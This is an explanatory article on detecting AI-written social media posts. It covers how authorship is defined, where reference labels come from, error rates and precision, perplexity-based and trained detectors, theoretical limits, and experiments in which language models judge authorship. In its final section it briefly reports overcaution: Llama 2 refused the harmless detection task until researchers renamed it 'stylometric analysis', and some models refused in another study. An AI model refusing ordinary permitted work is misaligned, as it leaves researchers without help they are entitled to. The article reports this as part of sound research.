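# Detecting AI-written social media posts: how reliable the labels are and how to validate them

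## What counts as an AI-written post, and how labelling errors are counted

Language models are programs trained on large collections of text to continue a passage with likely words. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone can use one to write a fluent social media post in seconds. Researchers, platforms and companies that sell detection software now label posts as written by a person or by an AI, using a detector, which is any procedure that takes a text and returns a score or a label for likely AI authorship. A detector can be a classifier trained on examples of both kinds of writing, a statistical test, or a general-purpose language model prompted to judge who wrote the text. All detectors make mistakes, and published estimates of how many differ enormously. Much of this variation comes from decisions people make before running a detector, about what "AI-written" means and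 which mistakes to count.

### One post, five histories

Readers can see the same text whether a person or an AI wrote it. For example, someone may have typed the post "The bus was late again, so I walked. Honestly, it was the best half hour of my week" exactly as it appears. They may have typed "bus was late again so i walked, honestly the best half hour of my week" and had an AI tool correct it, or given a chatbot only the idea of a pleasant walk after a late bus and posted the result. The post could also come from an automated account, where a script publishes lines from a list somebody wrote months ago, or from an agent account, where a language-model program both writes and publishes the posts and the events described may never have happened.

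| How the post arose | Source of the idea | Source of the wording | Operator of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed by a person | Person | Person | Person |
| Corrected by AI | Person | Person, then model | Person |
| Drafted by AI from a person's idea | Person | Model | Person |
| Posted by an automated account | Person | Person | Script |
| Posted by an agent acting alone | Model | Model | Model-driven program |

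Labelling a post "human or machine" gives a single answer for all three columns, although the answers can differ. People would ordinarily call the scripted account a bot, but a text detector is right to label its post "human". The detector is also right to label the chatbot user's post "AI", even though the user is a person.

Platforms tend to care about whether a person or a program runs an account. In March 2026 Reddit began asking accounts that behave like automated ones to prove that a person is behind them. It also moved its "[App]" label for automated accounts onto their profiles, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). A person who posts chatbot-written text passes that check, and Reddit leaves rules about such text to its communities. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* quotes Reddit's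 chief executive, Steve Huffman, calling AI writing "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)".

Agents like the one in the table's last row usually act with more human involvement than the table shows. On Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only, agents run on configuration files that their owners write, which *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares to "a programmable persona". In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Li used posting times to look for human involvement. The software behind the agents wakes them on a regular cycle, typically every four hours or more, so an agent acting alone should post at fairly even intervals, and a person stepping in would disrupt them. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular enough to look autonomous, while 54.8% were so irregular that Li classed them as human-influenced. Timing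 is indirect evidence, since a faulty server also makes an agent irregular, and Li's content-based markers of human involvement did not agree with the timing results. Still, a security hole let people post directly as any agent, so the forum's "agents only" label was a weak guarantee that an agent had written a post. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), also about Moltbook, restricts its findings to text that looks agent-like and makes no claim about who produced it.

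Most detectors analyze wording, although a few newer ones try to score the ideas separately. The definitions that matter most for detection are therefore also based on wording. AI-generated text is text whose wording a language model produced, whoever asked for it or posted it. AI-edited text is text that a person wrote and a model then reworded, lightly or heavily. By these definitions, the chatbot user's post and the agent's post are AI-generated, the corrected post is AI-edited, and the scripted post is human-written.

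### Where studies draw the line

Researchers have not agreed on these definitions. Geng and Poibeau (2025) collected several in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, the broadest of which covers anything "produced, modified, or extended by a machine" and would include the corrected bus post. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2023) treats detection as a yes-or-no question and defines its target as "cohesive, grammatically sound, and pertinent content generated by LLMs". Read literally, that definition excludes a post whose author told the model to be sloppy and add typos, which is not an unusual request on social media. Geng and Poibeau object that detectors in practice target only a subset of what models can write, probably the text that the most common and direct prompts produce.

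The same label can count as correct or as an error, depending on how "AI-written" is defined. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) took 300 texts written before language models were in wide use and had five models polish them, in steps from "extremely minor" to "major". GLTR, an early statistical detector, flagged 6.8% of the unpolished texts and 40.9% of those with extremely minor polishing by GPT-4o. The commercial detector GPTZero flagged 64.7% of texts with extremely minor polishing by Llama 2, an older model. Saha and Feizi count these flags as false accusations, because a person wrote the texts. Anyone who defines AI-written as "containing AI wording" would count them as correct detections. The detectors also did not track the amount of editing very well. For example, the classifier RoBERTa-large flagged 47.7% of texts with minor polishing and 52.0% of those with major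 polishing.

AI editing and AI generation affect style differently, so a single scale does not cover both well. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared them on five kinds of text, two of them from Reddit. Text that models generated from scratch had a more varied vocabulary than human text, by about two standard deviations, and higher entropy, a measure of how evenly a text spreads its word use. Editing raised variety only slightly and lowered entropy. Simple style measures could therefore tell edited text from generated text but did much worse at telling edited text from human text. A study that pools edited and generated posts as "AI" is averaging over two groups with different styles.

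Detectors differ in how they classify text that AI has edited. *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for mathematical and scientific text, has a separate class for AI-polished text but merges it with human writing in its public demonstration. *MixDetect* (2026) separates human, AI-edited and AI-generated text, and also scores how heavily each text was edited. The most thorough study of how to define AI-written text treats everything not clearly human as AI.

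In that study, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, argue that the usual two-way label is a badly posed question. Their evidence comes from an editor with a language model on call, in which 99 people wrote short essays and scientific pieces. The software logged every insertion, deletion and prompt, so for each word in the 362 texts they kept, they could trace whether the person, the model or both had produced it. They then held the texts fixed and varied the definition. They distinguish seven, which they call notions:

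- Three depend on origin and differ in the unit that gets a label: the whole document, a few long passages, or each sentence.
- Two add a policy. An AI sentence counts only if its prompt asked for something forbidden, or only if its content is of a forbidden kind.
- Two ignore origin and ask whether the phrasing occurs in a reference collection of human writing, either people's in general or one author's.

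They tested ten detectors on every definition except the single-author one, for which they had too few texts per person. The essays and detectors were the same under each definition. Pangram, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged 16% of human-labelled documents when a document counted as AI if the model had produced at least half of it. The figure was 34% when sentences were labelled instead of documents, and 60% when sentences counted as AI only if they came from prompts asking for more than language polishing. GPTZero's figures under the same three definitions were 12%, 18% and 54%.

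Some of this change comes from how the verdicts were counted. Dycke and colleagues converted every "mixed" verdict into "AI", while a document with 40% AI wording counted as human. A detector that correctly reported such a document as mixed was therefore counted as raising a false alarm. A language model also assigned the labels for the two policy notions, though two of the researchers checked 70 sentences by hand and largely agreed with it. The texts were essays of about 460 words, written in a study, so the percentages do not carry over to posts. Dycke and colleagues still consider the two-way label suitable for finding propaganda and bot networks, where a text is likely to be entirely human-written or entirely AI-written.

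The argument itself does carry over, and for posts it depends mainly on the minimum share of AI wording that makes a text "AI". Dycke and colleagues call this share τ and note that plausible policies set it anywhere from 10% to 50%. The AI tool that corrected the bus post added three words, "the", "it" and "was", and the corrected text has eighteen words. Ignoring punctuation and capitals, the AI share is 3/18, or 17%, so the post is AI-written if τ is 10% and human-written if τ is 50%. Some widely used test collections never state a τ. In two of those that Dycke and colleagues examined, every document in the polished portion was labelled "AI", including some in which they could trace no words to the model.

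### Where the reference labels come from

To measure a detector's errors, researchers compare its output with reference labels, the labels they treat as true. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives a compact way to think about them. Let Z be the full history of how a text came about, and let g be the rule that turns this history into a label, Y = g(Z). The detector has only the finished text, X. It can predict Y almost perfectly and still be useless to someone who wanted a different g. In practice researchers rarely have Z either, and they get their labels in one of five ways:

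- The experimenter makes them, by collecting human texts and having models write counterparts. The origin is certain, but the AI texts reflect the experimenter's prompts and not those of people who post.
- Researchers infer them from the date, taking text from before capable language models were public to be human. This yields no AI-written examples, and the human ones grow stale as topics and slang move on.
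- The writer or account discloses them. Many people who use AI keep quiet about it, and Moltbook shows that a declared "agent" may have a person typing.
- People judge them by reading. The readers' own mistakes then become the truth against which researchers score the detector.
- Researchers copy them from another detector. The new labels inherit the old errors, and agreement between the two shows only that they behave alike.

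MixDetect's editing scores rank texts in nearly the same order as those of an earlier detector, EditLens, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.94. This shows that the two measure something similar, but the correlations could be just as high if both detectors gave the same kind of human writing scores that were too high.

### The error measures

Once the texts have reference labels, a detector can flag an AI text, miss an AI text, flag a human text or clear a human text. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags, and specificity is one minus that rate. US federal courts consider a method's known or potential error rate when they decide whether to admit expert evidence (Mikros, 2025, *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*). A single accuracy figure does not show how often a detector misses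 AI texts or wrongly flags human ones, because it combines both errors in a proportion that depends on the test set's mix of AI and human texts.

Most detectors return a score, and someone has to choose a threshold above which a text is labelled "AI". Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text. Saha and Feizi, like many researchers, picked the threshold that gave each detector the highest accuracy on 300 human and 300 AI texts, which left most of them with false-positive rates between 1% and 8%. Choosing a threshold this way means treating a missed AI text and a falsely flagged person as equally bad, and assuming that half of all texts are AI-written. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" need not mean a 98% chance that an AI wrote the text. It could be the share of sentences that look AI-like, or a raw model score rescaled to resemble a probability.

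Researchers who want to compare detectors without choosing a threshold report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A detector with a good AUROC can still mislabel many texts at a particular threshold. In Dycke and colleagues' tests, Log Rank, a simple statistical detector, had an AUROC of 0.825 but flagged 98.6% of the human documents at the threshold they used.

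The AUROC also doesn't show where on the curve the mistakes fall. Suppose one detector scores 10% of human texts above every AI text and ranks the rest correctly. Another scores 10% of AI texts below every human text and ranks the rest correctly. Both have an AUROC of 0.9, but if the false-positive rate must stay at 1%, the first detector catches no AI texts and the second catches 90%. Sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate, usually 1% or lower, is therefore the useful measure for accusing people or finding rare AI posts. Fixing the rate also makes comparisons between detectors fair. *IdeaLens* (2026) reports 91.1% sensitivity for its detector at a false-positive rate of 0.6%, against 81.8% at 0.2% for a version of EditLens. Because the false-positive rates differ, these figures alone don't show which detector is better.

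### From error rates to precision

None of these measures answers the question most users have, which is how likely a flagged post is to be AI-written. That is precision, the share of flagged texts that really are AI-written, and it depends on prevalence, the true share of AI-written texts in the collection. Write p for prevalence, s for sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. Out of N texts, pN are AI-written and the detector flags s × pN of them. The other (1 − p)N are human-written, and it flags f × (1 − p)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags, N cancels:

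precision = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Take 10,000 posts, of which 5% are AI-written, and a detector with 90% sensitivity. It flags 450 of the 500 AI posts. With a false-positive rate of 1% it also flags 95 of the 9,500 human posts, so 450 of 545 flags are right. With a false-positive rate of 10% it flags 950 human posts, and only 450 of 1,400 flags are right. If 1% of the posts are AI-written, the same detector does much worse:

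| Prevalence | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 450 | 95 | 83% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 10% | 450 | 950 | 32% | 14.0% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% | 10.8% |

Benchmarks tend to hide how much a flag's reliability depends on the share of AI-written texts, because they often contain AI and human texts in roughly equal numbers. Schnell gives the example of a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Its flags are correct 95% of the time when half the essays are AI-written, but only about 16% of the time when 1% are.

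Even if a detector catches every AI text, more than half its flags are right only when its false-positive rate, f, is below p / (1 − p), where p is the prevalence of AI texts. That limit is about 5.3% at 5% prevalence and about 1.0% at 1% prevalence. Saha and Feizi tuned detectors with false-positive rates of up to 8% on untouched human text, and some of these would exceed even the 5.3% limit.

The last column of the table, the flag rate, is the share of all posts that a detector labels AI. Reports about "how much of the internet is AI" usually start from this figure. With a false-positive rate of 10%, a fivefold drop in the true share of AI posts lowers the flag rate only from 14.0% to 10.8%. Researchers can correct a flag rate for the detector's errors only if they know s and f for the kind of posts they are counting.

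## How detectors work and why short posts are hard

Most detectors are either statistical tests, which measure how predictable a text's wording is to an existing language model, or trained classifiers. Both kinds combine many weak clues in the wording into a score, and a social media post contains few of these clues.

### Perplexity and its blind spot

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A chatbot's replies consist mostly of tokens with high probabilities. People choose words for other reasons, so their writing usually contains more tokens that a model rates as unlikely. Perplexity measures this. For a text x of L tokens, its logarithm is

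log PPL(x) = −(1/L) × the sum over all positions of log p(token | the tokens before it)

Each term in the sum, with its minus sign, is the token's surprisal. Suppose a model gives "walked" a probability of 0.2 after "The bus was late again, so I", and gives "cartwheeled" a probability of 0.0001. Using natural logarithms, their surprisals are 1.6 and 9.2. Replacing "walked" with "cartwheeled" raises the average surprisal by 0.38 in a 20-token post but by only 0.003 in a 2,500-token essay, so a single odd word can change the label on a short post.

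The simplest detector flags any text with low perplexity. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes the original GPTZero as combining perplexity with "burstiness", or how much perplexity varies along the text.

Perplexity alone fails when the prompt asked for something strange. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The reply is predictable given the prompt, but a detector has only the reply, in which "capybara" and "astrophysics" are an unlikely pair. The text therefore got a higher perplexity than the average human text. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem. Later tests address it by comparing a text's probability with the probability expected for that kind of text.

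### Comparing a text with its alternatives

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared each text with slightly altered copies of itself. Their hypothesis is that a model's own output sits near a local peak of that model's probability, so nearly any small change makes it less likely. Human text has no such tendency, and small changes can raise or lower its probability. DetectGPT blanks out random two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone, and a second model, T5, fills the gaps. After about 100 such rewrites, the score is

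d(x) = log p(x) − the average of log p(rewrite)

In practice, DetectGPT divides d by the spread of the rewrites' values, and a high score points to AI. Mitchell and colleagues show that d approximates how sharply the model's log-probability curves downward around the text, which is why people call the method "probability curvature". On news-style articles by five models, DetectGPT's AUROC averaged 0.97, against 0.87 for the best older test. But Mitchell and colleagues computed each text's probabilities in that experiment with the model that had written it, which is rarely possible for a post of unknown origin. The method also suits paragraphs better than posts. 15% of an 18-word post is fewer than three words, so each rewrite changes only one or two places.

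Fast-DetectGPT removes most of the cost. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, leave the text as it is and sample alternative tokens at each position, 10,000 by default. One run of the model gives the probabilities of all of them. The score is

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the alternatives' log-probabilities. The method was 340 times faster than DetectGPT. It was also more accurate on text from models whose probabilities Bao and colleagues could not access. Using smaller open models as stand-ins, it reached an AUROC of 0.96 on ChatGPT text and 0.91 on GPT-4 text, against 0.82 and 0.62 for DetectGPT.

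In tests, AI passages typically scored around 3 and human ones around 0. That gap shrinks for shorter texts because the score is a difference divided by a standard deviation, σ. If tokens behave independently, the difference grows in proportion to length, while σ grows only with the square root of length. An AI passage one-ninth as long would therefore average about 1 instead of 3, while human texts would still scatter around 0 about as widely as longer ones do.

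Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, uses two closely related models, such as Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. Call the base model p and the tuned one q. The method first computes the text's log-perplexity under q. It then computes the cross-perplexity, which is the surprisal under q that one would expect if p had chosen the tokens:

log X-PPL(x) = −(1/L) × the sum over all positions, and over every token v in the vocabulary, of p(v) × log q(v)

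The Binoculars score is the ratio of the two:

B(x) = log PPL(x) / log X-PPL(x)

A low ratio means the actual tokens were less surprising than a model's choices would typically be, which points to AI. The capybara text scored 0.73, well under the 0.901 threshold, but DetectGPT classified it as human. Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT texts across news, stories and student essays, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

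Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both compare observed surprisal with expected surprisal, Fast-DetectGPT by subtracting and Binoculars by dividing. They remain standard points of comparison. *SPADE* (2026), for example, runs both with newer model pairs from the LLaMA and Qwen families. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a more recent variant, DNA-DetectLLM, which keeps the ratio but adds the surprisal of a "repaired" text, in which the scoring model's top choice replaces each token.

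These tests measure how easily a language model could have produced a text, so they can mistake some human writing for AI. The US Constitution scored 0.76 on Binoculars because models have largely memorized it, and 3 of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried were classified as machine-written. Random strings of tokens scored about 1.35, further into the human range than ordinary human writing, which scored about 1. Posts that consist of a famous quotation will probably score closer to AI text, and posts full of typos and odd strings will score closer to human text, whoever wrote them.

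Small software details also matter more when texts are short. *CrisisFake* (2026), which applies Binoculars to disaster-related posts, notes that the code it used averages cross-perplexity over slightly more positions than perplexity. In a 20-token post, one extra position carries 5% of the weight, which is a noticeable part of the gap between the average human score of about 1 and the usual threshold of 0.901.

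### Trained classifiers

Developers train a classifier by adjusting a language model's weights on labelled texts until it outputs a high number for AI text and a low one for human text. They don't have to specify which clues count. The usual starting point was RoBERTa, a model that Facebook researchers released in 2019, and OpenAI used it to build detectors for the output of its own GPT-2. Those detectors worked poorly on text from newer models. When Bao and colleagues tested the larger one, its AUROC was 0.69 on ChatGPT text and 0.56 on GPT-4 text. On GPT-4 stories it was 0.38, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. OpenAI released another classifier in 2023 and withdrew it the same year because of its low accuracy.

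GPTZero no longer relies on its original two statistics, but outsiders know little about how it now works. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), which used the tool to scan articles, calls it a black box and describes its output as the probabilities that AI wrote the whole text, that people did, and that both contributed.

Emi and Spero of Pangram Labs began with about 28 million human documents dated 2021 or earlier to train the company's commercial classifier. For each human document they used, a language model wrote a "synthetic mirror", a text on the same topic and of about the same length. For a restaurant review, the prompt gave the business, the star rating and the word count. The mirrors stop the classifier from relying on differences in topic or length, which would separate the two groups in training but would not reliably identify AI text in real use.

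More data of this kind stopped helping at around 40,000 examples per type of text, because most examples were easy and taught the classifier nothing new. Emi and Spero therefore looked for hard ones:

1. Train a first classifier on a random sample of human texts and their mirrors.
2. Run it on the rest of the human pool and collect the texts it wrongly flags.
3. Generate a mirror for each of these, add both to the training set, and train again.
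4. Repeat until the classifier stops improving.

This technique, called hard negative mining, cut the false-positive rate on held-out human texts from 2.29% to 0.02%. For reviews, the category closest to posts in length and tone, the rate fell from 1.81% to 0.02%.

Those held-out texts came from the same sources as the training data, and the ten listed text types don't include social media posts. Emi and Spero kept email out of training to see how the classifier handled an unfamiliar type of text, but their report gives the false-positive rate for email as 0.8% in one place and 0.00% in another. Their accuracy benchmark also excluded AI texts under 50 words and removed emojis. Hard negative mining can teach a classifier that a certain kind of plain human prose is human, but it can't add evidence that is missing from an 18-word post.

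### Scoring edits instead of authorship

Pangram Labs also has an open detector, which estimates how much AI editing a text has had instead of giving a yes or no. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) had commercial models edit human texts from before 2022, using 303 instructions that ranged from fixing mistakes to substantial rewriting. They measured how far each edited version had moved from its original, either by comparing numerical representations of the two texts' meaning or by counting the phrases in the edited version that closely matched phrases in the original. The detector learns to predict this distance from the edited text alone. On the polished texts that Saha and Feizi had made, Pangram's scores clustered near 0 and 1, while EditLens scores rose with the amount of polishing.

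Shan and colleagues treat scores from one version of EditLens below 0.16 as human, those above 0.63 as AI-generated, and those in between as edited. Such cut-offs are harder to interpret for short posts. As Thai and colleagues note, the best possible prediction is the text's average distance from all the originals that could have led to it. The tidy version of the bus post may therefore get a middling score because its origin is uncertain, even if AI edited it heavily or never touched it. The public *EditLens* demonstration recommends at least 50 words.

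*MixDetect* applies the idea to individual words. It separates how much of a text AI edited from how heavily AI edited those parts, because a few heavily rewritten words and many lightly changed ones can give the same total.

RAIDAR, a method from Mao, Vondrick and colleagues, asks a model to rewrite a text and counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions between the two versions. They found that models change human writing more than AI writing, which they attribute to models treating AI text as already high in quality. A model that turned the uncorrected 70-character bus post into the tidy version would make 16 edits. Given the tidy version, it might change nothing, even if a careful person had typed it, and that person's post would then look AI-written.

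RAIDAR's results also depend heavily on the threshold. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026), the report on a detection competition, used a baseline built on RAIDAR. The baseline's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.85 with one rule for setting the threshold and 0.53 with another.

### The dispute over whether detection is possible

Better methods cannot make a detector perfect if people and models sometimes write the same text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) sets a limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between human and AI text. TV is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between the chance that an AI text falls in the set and the chance that a human text does. It is 0 if people and models produce every text equally often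 and 1 if they never produce the same text.

The texts that a detector flags form one such set, so its sensitivity can't exceed its false-positive rate plus TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Averaging this limit over all false-positive rates gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

which is 0.68 when TV is 0.2. To catch 90% of AI texts with a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89.

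The bound is a theorem that holds however people or models write, but the pessimistic conclusion that Sadasivan and colleagues draw also assumes that more advanced models imitate human writing more closely and so reduce TV. They support this assumption with estimates for four sizes of GPT-2, in which larger models came closer to human web text. There are far too many possible texts to count directly, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and replaced each token with its group, which discards nearly all information about word choice. Mitchell and colleagues doubt the assumption. DetectGPT still worked well on the largest public models they tried, and they suggest that training on human feedback, which chatbots undergo, may weaken the link between a model's size and its closeness to human text.

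*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) accepts the bound but argues that detection is not hopeless, because TV describes texts of a given length and detectors often have more than one text. A Twitter account, for example, may have hundreds of posts. If one source, human or machine, wrote n texts independently, the TV between the human and machine distributions of such collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, unless people and models write in exactly the same way. By the paper's theorem, the number of texts needed for a given AUROC is proportional to 1/δ², where δ is the TV for a single text, so halving δ means collecting about four times as many.

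Both results can be true. Sadasivan and colleagues identify a limit on what anyone can learn from one text, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe how quickly that limit rises with more text. The second result offers little help with a single short post, because there is no more text to collect.

### A worked example of length

A simplified model shows why longer posts are easier to classify. Suppose a detector gives each token an independent score with a standard deviation of 1, and AI tokens score 0.1 higher on average than human ones. A single token then provides almost no evidence about who wrote it. Over n tokens, the average gap between the total scores of AI and human text is 0.1 × n, while the standard deviation of the total is only √n. The gap is therefore 0.1 × √n standard deviations.

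A 1% false-positive rate requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the human average. Sensitivity, the share of AI texts above that threshold, is Φ(0.1 × √n − 2.33), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z.

| Tokens | Gap in standard deviations | Sensitivity at 1% false positives | AUROC | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 3% | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1 | 9% | 0.76 | 0.38 |
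| 400 | 2 | 37% | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 2,500 | 5 | over 99% | over 0.99 | 0.99 |

The bus post is roughly 25 tokens long. The same detector catches nearly every AI essay of 2,500 tokens, but only about one in thirty AI posts as short as this one. In a collection of 10,000 such posts, 5% of them AI-written, it would flag about 17 AI posts and 95 human ones, so only 15% of its flags would be right. If the texts were 400 tokens long, it would flag 186 AI texts and still 95 human ones, so 66% of its flags would be right.

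At 25 tokens, TV is 0.20, which limits AUROC to 0.68 in theory, and the detector in the example reaches 0.64. No other detector could do better in this model, because adding up the scores already makes the best use of the evidence.

The gap of 0.1 is made up for this example, and a larger one would make shorter texts detectable. With a gap of 0.3 per token, 278 tokens would be enough instead of 2,500. Neighbouring words are also related, so each extra token usually adds less new evidence than the example assumes. Bao and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT improved steadily with length, though some other detectors did not.

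### Pooling an account's posts

When one post holds too little evidence, a detector can combine many posts from the same account. In the example above, combining 100 posts of 25 tokens gives 2,500 tokens and raises sensitivity from 3% to over 99%. Chakraborty and colleagues found that a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when they gave it pairs of texts from the same source instead of single texts. In the bell-curve model, two independent texts would raise AUROC only to about 0.81, so something besides the added evidence probably helped, perhaps the way they built the pairs.

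Pooling posts helps when their errors are independent and cancel out, but the errors in one author's posts may not be independent. If someone writes plain, predictable sentences in every post, each post's score shifts slightly towards "AI", and adding more posts makes the detector more confident in the same mistake.

Suppose people's average token scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, half the gap between human and AI text. On a single 25-token post, a threshold meant to give 1% false positives gives 1.2%. On 100 pooled posts, a threshold meant to give the same 1% rate wrongly flags 19% of human accounts. Raising the threshold restores the 1% rate, but if AI accounts vary as much as people do, the detector can then catch at most 37% of them, however many posts are pooled.

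Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to related texts by assuming that texts depend on each other only within independent groups. Detection then requires more texts when the dependence is stronger or the groups are larger. This assumption fits a long document with several topics better than it fits an account, whose posts all share one author and arguably form a single group that grows with every post.

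Pooling also assumes that all of an account's posts have the same origin. If AI wrote only half of the 100 posts, the average gap halves and sensitivity falls from over 99% to 57%, and it is unclear what the right label for such an account would be. Pooling failed on at least one real botnet. A researcher who pools posts needs to measure the false-positive rate on whole human accounts, because the rate for single posts can greatly underestimate it.

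## Experiments in which language models are asked who wrote a text

Using a general-purpose language model as a detector takes no training data, so anyone with a chatbot can do it. Researchers who tried it in 2023 got results too erratic to use. By late 2026 the strongest models matched the best trained detectors on long documents, but their accuracy on social media posts is much less clear.

### From a question to a label

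The simplest prompt is a question followed by the text. Bhattacharjee and Liu (2023), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, asked "Is the following generated by an AI or written by a human" and sorted each free-form reply into "human-written", "AI-generated" or "unclear". They had first tried a stricter prompt that listed three permitted answers, but ChatGPT did not always give one of them, and it mislabelled texts that it labelled correctly when asked the looser question.

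Researchers who run an open model themselves can score a text without having the model write a reply. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) did this with six models in *Detecting the Machine*. The model gives every token a probability of starting the answer, and a script compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has 0.3 and "no" has 0.1, the score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, instead rated each text from 0 to 10 on seven traits, such as personal voice and formulaic phrasing, and reported the average.

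A number in a model's reply needs a definition, as a detector's percentage does. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked for the share of the text that AI produced, from 0 to 1, and counted 0.5 or higher as AI. Their prompt also asked the model to list its observations before giving a verdict, with a quotation for each, and to state whether each one suggested a human or AI author and how strongly. The model then had to weigh the observations and name the deciding factor.

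Language models sometimes give replies that can't be used as labels. In an early run by Baidya and colleagues, 87% to 90% of the replies from one model, Qwen2.5-14B, had no usable verdict because the software cut them off too soon. Llama 2 tended to refuse the task until the researchers described it as "stylometric analysis" instead of AI detection. Desai and colleagues dropped 454 of their 37,575 documents because at least one of ten models refused or gave an answer that their script couldn't read. That loss is small, but a study of abusive or political posts might lose more, and the lost posts would not be a random sample.

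### Lopsided errors in the first tests

Bhattacharjee and Liu tested GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and GPT-4. Most of their texts came from TuringBench, a collection of news-style articles by 19 older text generators, with human articles from CNN and the Washington Post. GPT-3.5 judged test sets of about 2,000 articles, and GPT-4 judged the first 500.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made opposite mistakes. GPT-3.5 recognized fewer than half of the AI articles from most of the generators, but it wrongly labeled only about 4% of the human articles as AI. GPT-4 flagged 97% to 100% of the AI articles, which would look excellent in a test without human texts. But it also flagged more than 95% of the human articles, so its labels carried almost no information about who wrote an article.

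GPT-4's failure was specific to TuringBench. It made almost no mistakes on human-written New York Times articles or on film reviews, and it did very well on human-written tweets. Bhattacharjee and Liu suspect that stray characters left over from web scraping caused the errors on TuringBench. Scraped posts could have the same problem, since truncated links and leftover markup could shift labels for reasons unrelated to authorship.

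They also suggest trusting GPT-3.5 only when it labels a text human, because it was good at recognizing human writing. But it also labeled a large share of the AI texts human, so that label is weak evidence that a person wrote the text. When they showed it 2,000 news articles written by ChatGPT, it identified two as AI and called more than half human.

### The wording of the question

Baidya and colleagues used two collections of text a little closer to social media. They contain answers to questions, mostly from a Reddit community where people explain things in simple terms. Each human answer is paired with an AI answer of similar length, written by ChatGPT in the HC3 collection and by Mistral-7B, a small open model, in the ELI5 collection.

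Several of the open models tended to answer "no" whatever the text was. Such a model labels nearly every text as human-written when asked "Was this text generated by an AI language model?" and as AI-written when asked "Was this text written by a human?" For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, Baidya and colleagues switched to the second question and subtracted the model's average bias towards "no", measured over 50 prompts, from every answer. Its AUROC rose to 0.81, after ranging from 0.36 to 0.71 in the original version of the experiment.

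They credit both corrections for the gain, but the subtraction can't have raised the AUROC, because it shifts every text's score in the same direction and leaves their ranking unchanged. It only affects which texts fall above a fixed threshold. Reversing the labels doesn't explain the gain either, because that would turn an AUROC of 0.36 into 0.64. The new wording, or some other change to the setup, must have led the model to rank the texts differently, even though the two questions are logically equivalent.

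Other changes to the prompt had large effects too:

- **Labelled examples.** For every model but the two smallest, adding examples to the prompt made the results worse. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC on HC3 fell from 0.85 to 0.72, and Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 0.67 to 0.32, which is worse than guessing.
- **Step-by-step reasoning.** This raised Llama 2 to 0.88 and 0.90 on the two collections but lowered GPT-4o-mini from 0.91 to 0.77 on ELI5. These tests used only 30 texts for Llama 2 and 50 for GPT-4o-mini, so neither result is very secure.

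The best prompted judge was GPT-4o-mini, at 0.91 on ELI5. A RoBERTa classifier trained only on the other collection ranked the same kind of text better, at 0.97. At its default threshold, however, the classifier was right about 80% of the texts, compared with about 88% for GPT-4o-mini. The classifier gave human texts higher scores on the unfamiliar collection, so it wrongly flagged many of them as AI-written. In this case the prompted judge handled a new kind of text better, though the comparison is between results on 200 texts and on 5,716.

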